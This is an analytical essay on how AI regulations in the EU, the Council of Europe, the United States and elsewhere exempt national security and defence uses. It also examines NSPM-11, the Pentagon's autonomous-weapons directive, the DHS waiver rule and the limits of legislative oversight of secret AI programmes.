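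A company clearly owes these duties for a model it sells on the open market, even if an intelligence service buys it. The duties are less clear if the company trains a separate version, with fewer safeguards, only for a defence ministry. The exemption covers only systems, not models, so the company may still owe its duties for that version. But it could argue that it never placed the version on the market.

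### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024) is a treaty from a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and it is open to states outside Europe. It treats national security and national defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that the state respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. A government may still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether and attaches no such understanding.

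The difference between the defence and national-security clauses probably owes more to institutional history than to any view that armies deserve more freedom than spies. The Council of Europe (2024) notes in its explanatory report that the drafters took the defence clause from the organisation's founding statute, which excludes defence from its work. They added that international law still covers military AI. For national security, the report lists the conditions that human rights treaties already impose. Any interference with rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, where those treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate.

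Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national-security clause, Article 3(2), a "blanket exemption". This is accurate for the convention's own requirements, but states keep their other obligations. During the drafting, the civil society organisation ECNL (2023) argued that treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already let governments restrict rights for national security if the restrictions are lawful, necessary and proportionate. If so, governments did not need a blanket exception. The final text includes the exemption anyway, on the understanding that states will respect those treaties.

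The convention's drafters wanted states to adopt measures, such as oversight and transparency requirements, that make existing human rights effective when governments use AI. They did not intend to create new rights. If an intelligence service's model wrongly flags someone as a threat, that person still has a right to privacy. But because of the national-security exemption, the convention does not oblige the state to adopt the measures that might help that person discover the mistake.

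The convention covers the civilian uses of a system that also has a security use. It also covers ordinary policing, but according to the explanatory report, only in so far as national security interests are "not at stake". In practice, the government makes the initial decision about whether they are.

### American guidance and Chinese rules

The American rules for civilian agencies contain both a waiver and an exemption. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's memorandum M-25-21, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before deployment and assess its likely effects. If a use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop it.

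An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

No such procedure applies to AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal law uses that term for systems involved in intelligence, weapons or the command of military forces, but not for those used in routine administration such as payroll. The companion memorandum on buying AI has the same exclusion, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices even for their other systems, although Vought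 encourages them to. Neither they nor the Pentagon has to publish the yearly list of AI uses required of other agencies.

Other executive rules govern national security systems instead of M-25-21, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and, since June 2026, NSPM-11. M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a claimant could not sue under it if a welfare office ignored it. The exemption therefore mainly deprives the public of the information in the published lists and waiver summaries.

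China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public fall outside the measures. A model that the Chinese army runs on its own network is therefore excluded on the same grounds as one that a factory uses internally, rather than under a specific military exemption. The measures do mention national security, but as a reason to control what companies' models produce.

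### Exemptions in other countries

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, India, Brazil and Kenya. None of the twenty hosts a frontier AI company, so the United States and China are excluded. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The contrast between regulated companies and exempt ministries is therefore largely European, since in most of the other jurisdictions the companies that build the models have few binding duties either.

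The researchers deliberately left out defence and national security. They found exemptions similar to the EU's across their sample, and they point out that governments often regulate security uses through separate, unpublished rules. Outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist, so a count of defence rules would have been incomplete everywhere. For civilian AI, the researchers could record a "confirmed absence" only after they had searched every type of official source for a jurisdiction, found nothing, and put their report on it to an outside expert. If they could not finish a search, they marked the result as uncertain.

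The mapping supports the premise that exemptions are common, though it does not count them. Exemptions and an empty public record do not show that an army has no rules for its AI. Whether unpublished rules exist hardly matters to ordinary people, who cannot go to court over a rule they cannot show to exist, but it matters much more to an inspector or parliamentary committee with access to secrets, who could hold the agency to such a rule. The mapping also excludes court judgments, so it would miss duties that judges derive from older laws.

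### From an intelligence service to the border police

Suppose a European intelligence service buys access to a commercial model and uses it to build a tool that finds suspicious patterns in travel records. The service uses the tool to look for foreign spies. A few months later it lends the tool to the border police, who use it for one summer to choose which travellers to question.

Suppose an intelligence service lends an AI tool to the border police for ordinary law enforcement. The national-security exemption applies while only the intelligence service uses the tool, but the AI Act covers the police's use, even if the loan is temporary. The police must then ensure that the tool complies, and under the Commission's guidelines they should check this before they start using it. That may be hard, because the intelligence service had no reason to build the tool to the Act's standards and may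 refuse to show the police how it works.

The timing also helps the police. The Act classes several uses of AI in border control as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. If the summer in question was 2026, the police had to respect the Act's bans, such as the ban on predicting crime from a person's profile alone, but not the high-risk duties. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for types of system already on the market or in service before the deadline, as long as their design does not change significantly. The police might argue that the tool qualifies because the intelligence service had already used it.

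The police could also claim that the exemption still applied because they were looking for terrorists. The Court's definition of national security includes terrorism, but the Act counts preventing threats to public security as law enforcement. A judge could decide which reading applies if someone found out that the intelligence service had lent the police the software and brought a case. On paper, the Act's exemption is narrower than the premise suggests, and the intelligence service cannot pass it on with the software. In practice, secrecy could still give the police much the same freedom.

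The result would be different if the service lent the tool to Frontex, the EU's border agency. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act covers the activities of Frontex and the police agency Europol, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU bodies' use of AI. In the United States, M-25-21 would probably apply if a border agency installed its own copy of such a tool. If its officers instead logged in to a system run by an intelligence agency, they could argue that they were using part of a national security system.

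### The case for exemptions

Defenders of exemptions can argue that inspections put secrets at risk. An inspector's file on a targeting system would list the objects that the system fails to recognise, and an enemy who obtained the file would know how to hide. Formal assessments can also take months, while a service that discovers a new kind of attack may need a model to counter it within days. In the EU, the argument is also constitutional, because an EU-wide law governing intelligence services would take a power that the member states kept for themselves in the EU treaties. Finally, rules written for civilian software, such as programs that sort job applications, may not suit military systems such as submarines.

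The first two reasons support special procedures better than they support complete exemptions. Inspectors can hold security clearances, and courts can hear evidence in private. A law could deal with urgency through a waiver like the one in M-25-21, which lets the responsible official set aside a requirement that would obstruct critical operations but requires the official to record why. An agency under pressure might grant waivers routinely, but a reviewer could examine the record of each decision.

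The constitutional reason is stronger, at least as a defence of the EU's exemption. The treaties reserve responsibility for national security to each member state, so a national government can fairly tell the EU to stay out of its intelligence service's work. But this only settles which legislature should make the rules, and gives the national parliament no reason to leave that work unregulated. If parliament passes no rules, the state is not exercising the responsibility reserved to it.

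### Which other laws still apply

An exemption from an AI law leaves every other law in place. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the states of Hesse and Hamburg had given their police too broad a power to analyse stored data automatically. The judges needed no AI statute because they relied on a constitutional right to control one's personal information. People in Europe may also have claims under the European Convention on Human Rights. Treaties on armed conflict bind armies regardless of any exemption in an AI law.

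Two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice on 6 October 2020 show how an ordinary privacy law can apply to intelligence work. *Privacy International*, one of the two, concerned British ministers' power to order telecoms companies to give the security and intelligence agencies bulk data on their customers' communications. The British government argued that national security lay outside EU law. The Court answered that a measure taken to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable", a phrase the European Commission quotes in its guidelines. Because the companies were processing personal data under EU privacy rules, a law telling them what to do with the data had to respect those rules. The Court held that the rules did not allow a general and indiscriminate handover.

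In *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned French and Belgian laws, the Court allowed governments more. A state may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it and make a binding decision. A state may also require automated analysis of all users' traffic and location data for signs of terrorism, but only under the same kind of threat and review. The criteria for the analysis must be reliable and must not discriminate, and a person must re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone. These duties are enforceable and apply to a form of AI, and the judgment came almost four years before the AI Act.

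Verfassungsblog argues that the Act's exemption contravenes this case law and that a future ruling could reconcile the two. "Contravenes" may be too strong, because the Court was interpreting other laws and legislators can give a new law a narrower scope. Yet the privacy directive in those cases also excluded state security activities, and the Court still applied it to the companies. But the AI Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", which would make it harder for the Court to bring a company working for an intelligence service under the Act.

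The judgments could matter to AI companies, which store large numbers of private conversations. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court set similar limits on orders to hosting services under the EU's general data protection law, though the case did not concern chatbots. Both judgments apply only when a government makes a company process the data. An intelligence service that taps a cable itself and runs a model over what it collects is bound instead by national law, including the constitution, and by the European Convention. Britain lost *Privacy International* and left the EU's legal order less than three months later.

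## Rules that governments write for themselves

Staff at agencies exempt from AI law still have instructions to follow. In the United States, most of these are executive rules, such as presidential memoranda and Pentagon directives, which the government can revoke itself.

An executive rule binds officials roughly as a staff manual binds a shop's employees. An employee who ignores the manual may lose the job, but a customer usually can't sue just because an employee broke it. Similarly, an analyst who runs a forbidden search on someone's messages disobeys a superior. In Hohfeld's terms, the superior holds a claim against the analyst and the power to waive it, while the person whose messages the analyst searched has neither.

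That person may still have a claim under other law, just as a customer can sue an assistant who injures them, whatever the manual says. American courts also sometimes make agencies follow their own formal regulations, a principle that dates to the Supreme Court's 1954 *Accardi* decision. It is much harder to base a lawsuit on an internal memorandum, particularly if it includes a disclaimer that it creates no rights.

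### How NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25

President Joe Biden issued NSM-25, a memorandum on AI in national security, in October 2024. A framework published with it banned certain uses of AI, identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an American campaign group.

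President Trump revoked NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, with one sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that "rescinds and replaces" them. The restrictions had lasted less than two years, and Congress voted on neither memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

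NSPM-11 has four "pillars". Adoption means agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and building it in-house where security or the mission requires. Assurance covers testing, reliability and control. Accountability covers civil liberties, for which commanders and agency heads remain responsible.

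The two memoranda also differ on who tests frontier models. Under Biden, companies could volunteer their models for testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency. NSPM-11 moves testing into the security agencies and makes it a condition of contracts, according to Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

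| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A list in the framework | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
| High-impact uses | Identified, with extra scrutiny | No such category |
| Minimum risk practices | Set out in the framework | A general duty to test, with details left to later policies |
| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary, through a civilian body | By the security agencies, under contract |

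NSPM-11's ban on unlawful or unauthorized surveillance adds little to existing law. Unlawful surveillance was already banned, and the word "unauthorized" only stops officials from starting a lawful programme that nobody has approved. That approval usually comes from within the executive. If no law forbade an agency to buy people's location records and analyse them with a frontier model, NSPM-11 would not forbid it either, once the right official had approved it.

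EPIC correctly objects that the text of NSPM-11 tells agencies little about how to protect people's rights and does not replace the Biden framework it revoked. However, the memorandum also orders the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to write a policy on AI in national security systems. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". The budget office and the committee could therefore restore much of the Biden framework, including minimum practices for high-impact uses, or decide that little of M-25-21 is appropriate.

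EPIC also worries that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens. A memorandum can't take those protections away, and this one requires agencies to follow the law. But the wording could still lead an agency to train its staff to check a system's effects on citizens, and they may then overlook its effects on foreigners who live in the country legally.

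The administration argues that NSM-25 slowed the agencies down. The White House's *Fact Sheet* calls the memorandum outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers. The *Fact Sheet* also says that civil liberties are "non-negotiable" and that officials remain accountable through the chain of command. A president is entitled to change a predecessor's instructions, and the next one could restore the Biden framework just as quickly.

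### Policies due by October 2026

NSPM-11 left many details to later documents. The policy on national security systems and a classified annex on sensitive issues were both due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Because the public can't read the annex, it can't know whether the annex adds or relaxes limits.

A larger set of documents was due within 120 days, by 3 October, including a joint strategy for managing AI risk, standard methods for testing systems, a training curriculum and faster procedures for buying models from several companies. These documents may affect daily practice more than the memorandum, because they determine what an official must do before switching a system on. It is unclear how many the agencies finished on time. NSPM-11 doesn't require the agencies to tell the public whether they have met a deadline and sets no penalty for missing one.

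### Who can enforce NSPM-11

NSPM-11 ends by stating that it gives nobody a right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, its agencies or its staff. Courts of law historically awarded money and courts of equity issued orders, so the clause is meant to rule out suits for either. A traveller whom an AI system wrongly flagged as a threat could not win a case by showing that officials had skipped the tests the memorandum requires.

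Presidents of both parties routinely end orders and memoranda this way, and NSM-25 very probably had the same clause. If so, even the more protective of the two memoranda gave the public no duty it could enforce in court, and Trump took away no one's right to sue when he changed what officials had to do. People did lose the benefit of instructions that officials might have obeyed, and that loss could be large.

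The only specific sanction in NSPM-11 applies to suppliers. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Many observers trace this rule to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An agency can keep such a company for up to a year under a waiver, which the agency's head must report in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

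For a supplier, NSPM-11 spells out the penalty, the exceptions and the deadline for reporting them. It has no comparable procedure for an agency that breaks the rules on surveillance. It says that commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable", but not who would judge them or what would happen to them. Its drafters may have thought a procedure unnecessary, because military discipline and employment rules already provide penalties.

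### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is much older than either memorandum. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the military to design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

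This does not require a person to approve every strike. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in one valley during the next hour. The drone picks the individual tanks, so it is an autonomous weapon, but the commander has judged that only enemy tanks are likely to be there. The directive can allow this if testing shows that the drone will keep to the intended time and area, and will break off or ask an operator if it can't. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

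The directive relies mainly on two rounds of senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. They check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests, that its operators can understand it and switch it off, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

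Some weapons need no such review. They include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden missile or drone attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt too. The selected target can be a particular formation of tanks, but not tanks in general. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures designed to keep other targets out of its view. The classification therefore depends partly on how the military intends to use a weapon, and officials could exempt one from review by changing the procedures or the definition without changing the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions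 in the next version.

The directive also excludes cyber operations and systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear whether it covers targeting software such as Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, senior officials might have to review software that now reaches commanders through an easier process.

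NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026. By early December no news outlet had reported a new version, so it is unclear what will change, or whether the Pentagon has already made changes privately. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June about the risks of a hasty revision, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. A Senate committee has since approved a bill that would put rules on autonomous weapons into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

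Hegseth had already weakened the directive in practice by cutting the staff who apply it. The directive requires the Pentagon's office for operational testing to judge whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standards for realistic tests. Hegseth's reorganisation cut the office's civilian workforce from 126 posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there. Work that only a directive requires is non-statutory, so a defence secretary can drop it far more easily than work that Congress requires.

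The meaning of a rule can also change while its wording stays the same. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's guidance on "Responsible AI", a set of principles on safety, testing and lawful use. In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that added to the term's meaning. Responsible AI now also involves using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

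### Whether officials follow their own rules

Defenders of executive rules can point out that officials have strong reasons to obey them. A soldier who disobeys an order may face a court martial, and a civilian may lose a promotion, a security clearance or a job. These penalties are more immediate and more certain than a lawsuit from an outsider, who would first have to discover the secret programme. Internal checks can also come earlier than lawsuits. Under Directive 3000.09, lawyers must review an autonomous weapon before formal development, perhaps years before it could harm anyone. Inspectors general can also examine classified work that a judge might decline to consider.

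The GAO's report of 14 October 2026 is the best public evidence on how well self-written rules work for AI. Its auditors surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

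Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came from a memo, not a "department instruction", but that people who build AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important. The tenets thus had some influence but little force. The review covered only ten of the Pentagon's 378 reported uses of AI, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the results can't show how common the problem is. They do show that an order from senior leaders doesn't guarantee compliance, even when no court or hostile outsider is involved.

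One reason is that few people have the job of promoting the guidance. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help the services solve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's Responsible AI plan remained incomplete.

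The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter. It had not carried them out by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report came out. More worryingly, officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts. In a speech in January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". An official who hears this from the top of the chain of command will probably not expect to be punished for skipping a test.

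The other main defence of executive rules is that they adapt faster than statutes, but this isn't always true. Trump replaced NSM-25 in a day, but the Pentagon waited ten years to reissue Directive 3000.09, in 2023, even though AI had changed enormously in that time. The EU's legislators, by comparison, amended the AI Act about two years after adopting it. NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, which would be a real advantage over most legislation if the Pentagon keeps to the schedule.

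### The waiver in the Homeland Security directive

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the American immigration and border agencies, has one of the more detailed AI directives. It covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems as well as ordinary ones. It prohibits improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals" and improper predictions of their future behaviour. Staff may not arrest someone, search them or deny them benefits solely because of an AI system's output.

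A revision that took effect in September 2026 kept these prohibitions but allowed the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement of the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult relevant colleagues and record the technical and operational reasons. A waiver must also be consistent with the law, regulations and government-wide policy.

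These conditions protect people less than they seem to. Part of the department's list of prohibited uses only repeats the law. The January 2025 version, for example, banned "unlawful or improper" large-scale surveillance, CDO Magazine reported. A waiver can't permit unlawful surveillance, so it can only allow lawful surveillance that the department considers improper. That is the only surveillance against which the ban added any protection to existing law.

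The change could affect a contract that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), one of the department's agencies, agreed to in September. ICE will pay Thomson Reuters Special Services $125 million for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud before it happens. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* reports that, according to a spokesperson, ICE would assess any AI in the project against the directive. If the assessment found that the system made improper predictions of people's behaviour, ICE could now ask the chief AI officer for a waiver. Under the old version, it would probably have had to change the system or persuade the department to rewrite the directive. Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk reports that the officer has granted a waiver.

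Tom Bowman, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that a rule with "its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that a waiver has no expiry date and requires no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and no notice to Congress or the public. M-25-21 is stricter, requiring waivers to be reported to the budget office and certified every year. NSPM-11 does limit waivers for suppliers that have broken its policies to one year.

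Bowman goes slightly too far, because a ban that officials can lift only with written reasons still makes them stop and justify themselves. An inspector general who obtained the record could question those reasons. But the people under surveillance would not know that the ban had protected them or that officials had lifted it.

The revision also narrowed other safeguards. The older version required human oversight whenever AI contributed to a significant or final decision by the department, while the new one requires it only for high-impact uses. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now must ensure that it "complies" with them. A system could comply with every privacy rule and still reduce people's privacy, for instance by combining records that the department had kept separate.

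### Whether Congress should write the rules instead

Nguyen views NSPM-11 more favourably than EPIC does. He describes it as "neither deregulation nor acceleration" and thinks it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. That description is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's order that agencies accelerate the use of AI, but he is right that the memorandum requires more than speed. Systems must work reliably in unexpected conditions, and their users must be able to monitor and correct them.

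Nguyen also notes that NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance but does not specify who decides what is lawful when the law is unclear. The AI company, the executive, the courts and Congress could all claim that role, and in a secret programme the executive will usually decide first. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main parts of NSPM-11 into statute, including the surveillance ban and the revised rules on autonomous weapons, so that they become a credible commitment.

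Horowitz, who has left the Pentagon and wrote the other half of the Council on Foreign Relations assessment, is less confident. He argues that a system based on human accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks. In his view, the administration has shown throughout its time in office that it sees no limits on executive power, so its promise in a memorandum to follow the chain of command and the rule of law carries less weight. He adds that some people fear parts of the administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules either. Turning the directive into a statute would stop a defence secretary from lawfully rewriting it alone, but someone outside the executive would still have to find out when officials broke it.

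## Secrecy and oversight by legislatures

Some legislators are allowed to see secret material, so they can discover violations that the public never hears about. Ashley Deeks argues in her book *The Double Black Box* that AI will make this access less useful.

### The double black box

An intelligence service might use a model to pick out residents who may be working for a hostile state. Classification would hide the tool's existence, its budget, the data it uses and the names it produces, so the public and most legislators would know nothing about it. A legislator with the right clearance could learn all of this and still not learn why the model picked out a particular person. The engineers could say how often the model was right in tests, but they might be unable to explain any single result, because it comes from billions of numerical settings that nobody chose by hand.

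Secrecy makes an AI model harder to understand. Outside researchers test commercial models for errors, and customers complain when a product fails. A classified model gets neither kind of scrutiny, and the people it wrongly flags can't complain because they don't know it exists. Using a model also makes a secret programme harder to inspect. In an ordinary secret programme, an inspector can read the file and see which official decided what, and why. If the file contains only a model's score, the inspector learns much less.

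According to Patel's review, Deeks expects government lawyers to struggle to trace a model's training data, especially if a contractor trained the model. Congress may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much the weapon did without human direction, or whether it contributed to civilian deaths. It also may not know that analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report. Legislators would then have trouble deciding which incidents to investigate.

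An investigator can partly inspect the model by rerunning a case with one fact changed to see whether the result changes, which is impossible with a human analyst's memory. But this works only if the agency has kept the right version of the model and its data, and the investigator knows how to use them.

### How legislatures check secret work

A legislature can refuse to pay for a programme, even a secret one. In the United States, the intelligence budget is in a classified annex that has the legal status of public law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Any senator may read the annex under the committee's rules. Control through the budget works well for satellites, which are expensive and have one main purpose. But an agency that has already paid for a general-purpose model can put it to a new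 use at little extra cost, without a new budget line that would alert the committee.

Congress also uses its control over funding to make officials report to it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate's defence bill contains many reporting duties and restricts travel by some officials until they meet specified objectives.

Committees that meet in private get more detail, but their members can't tell voters what they learn. The American constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there, but a senator who revealed a secret in Congress could lose the committee seat. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret warrantless surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse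 it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the public learned of the programme from the *New York Times* more than two years later. A legislator hearing about a frontier model in such a briefing would need technical help even more.

Laws can also require the government to report individual operations. The American defence secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this deadline with the quarterly briefings on offensive cyber operations, each of which covers three months of activity. It omits a provision of the defence act for fiscal 2018 that also requires written notice within 48 hours of a sensitive military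 cyber operation. But an operation that officials do not class as sensitive may appear only in a quarterly briefing. In that case, a system that chooses its own targets could break into hundreds of networks between two briefings, and legislators might never hear of the decision to launch it.

The legal authority for an operation also determines who hears about it. Covert actions are reported to the intelligence committees, or in extraordinary circumstances to only eight senior members of Congress at first, while the Pentagon's cyber operations are reported to the defence committees. If both kinds of operation use the same model in one programme, each committee could see only part of that programme. Congress could tighten the quarterly rule in its annual defence bill, and *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a section on modifying it.

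Inspectors general work inside the agency and can follow a programme for longer than a committee can. Their oversight of AI depends on the agency's records and on having staff who can interpret them.

A legislature must also want to use its oversight powers. Deeks points out that both American parties see AI as key to winning a new cold war with China, which may leave Congress with little interest in oversight. Congress has still passed some rules. According to the legal research institute LawAI, the defence act for fiscal 2026 told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the models it uses.

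### Oversight bodies in six democracies

In October 2026, Malik and colleagues asked whether any of six national oversight bodies could lawfully receive a report on a particular AI cyber operation while it was under way. Five of the six can see at least some classified material in private, but the researchers found that the laws granting this access often exclude information about ongoing operations.

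| Oversight body | Access to secrets | Obstacle to examining an ongoing operation |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action, but military cyber operations go to other committees |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the operation is over |
| Australian joint committee on intelligence | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |
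| French parliamentary delegation | Yes | The law excludes ongoing operations and the government's instructions for them |
| German oversight panel | The government must inform it but can refuse | Its remit covers the intelligence services and not the army's cyber forces |
| Indian defence committee | No legal right | It has no right to classified briefings at all |

By this count, only the American committees qualify, and only for operations that the government runs as covert action. Malik and colleagues attribute the pattern to a political bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets with legislators who promised not to second-guess operations in progress. The bargain is understandable, since a committee that leaked or meddled could get agents killed. But some AI operations have no obvious end. If a surveillance model runs continuously for years, a bar on reviewing ongoing operations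 could prevent legislators from ever examining it.

The British rule has exceptions. The prime minister can ask the committee to look at a live operation, and an agency can volunteer information about one. Neither exception helps much if the government doesn't want the committee to know about the operation.

The researchers did the scoring themselves, and nobody has yet applied the French and German rules to a military cyber operation of this kind. As a check, they had a language model score the same bodies in three runs. The runs matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53% of cases, but in all three, the model scored only the American body, out of six, as able to receive such a report. Runs of the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three lawyers.

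Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify its oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for an offensive cyber operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets in general terms and the foreseeable side effects. It would also confirm that officials had established who was responsible and had weighed the expected harm against the military aim. The committee could then privately question the people who did that review. Several officials would find it harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning than to write a false memo.

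The proposal borrows from Canada to protect operations in progress. A Canadian minister can block a parliamentary committee's review of an ongoing activity if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and lift the block when the activity ends. Under the proposal, the committee would have the notice from the start, even if it had to wait to examine the decision. It would eventually publish its findings with secrets removed.

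The 72-hour deadline for notifying the committee runs from authorisation, so an attack that takes minutes could be over before the committee hears of it. The scheme therefore gives legislators a record to examine rather than a veto. It would also leave out targeting software and domestic surveillance, which affect far more people. In one version, the duty to notify begins only once officials have made an internal finding about who commands the system, and the researchers admit that a government could avoid making that finding. They would close this gap by tying the duty to the authorisation itself. They also concede that nobody has tested whether questioning officials in this way keeps them honest in their notices.

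### Deeks's remedies and Patel's criticisms

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute that would restrict high-risk AI in national security. The statute would require reports like those for covert action. It would also require notice of certain AI decisions, modelled on the War Powers Resolution, under which presidents must tell Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Finally, it would keep AI out of nuclear command and control and create a joint committee on AI.

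Patel thinks reports to Congress would improve on the present system, but doubts that these reporting models fit AI. Troops are sent at a specific time, whereas a system that supports commanders on the battlefield may run day and night and produce thousands of results, so Congress would have to decide which ones must be reported. The committee would receive too many reports to review if the rule were too broad, and would miss a slow rise in errors if it were too narrow. Patel also asks whether members and their staff could evaluate the information, and whether they would need case studies or simulations to understand it.

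This criticism is stronger against one-off notices than against the statute. Congress could ask for a notice when an agency first uses a model for a new purpose, when it lets the model act with less human approval, or when errors pass a set level. Each of these events happens on a specific date, even if the system runs continuously. Someone would still have to choose the error level, and the agency itself would measure the errors.

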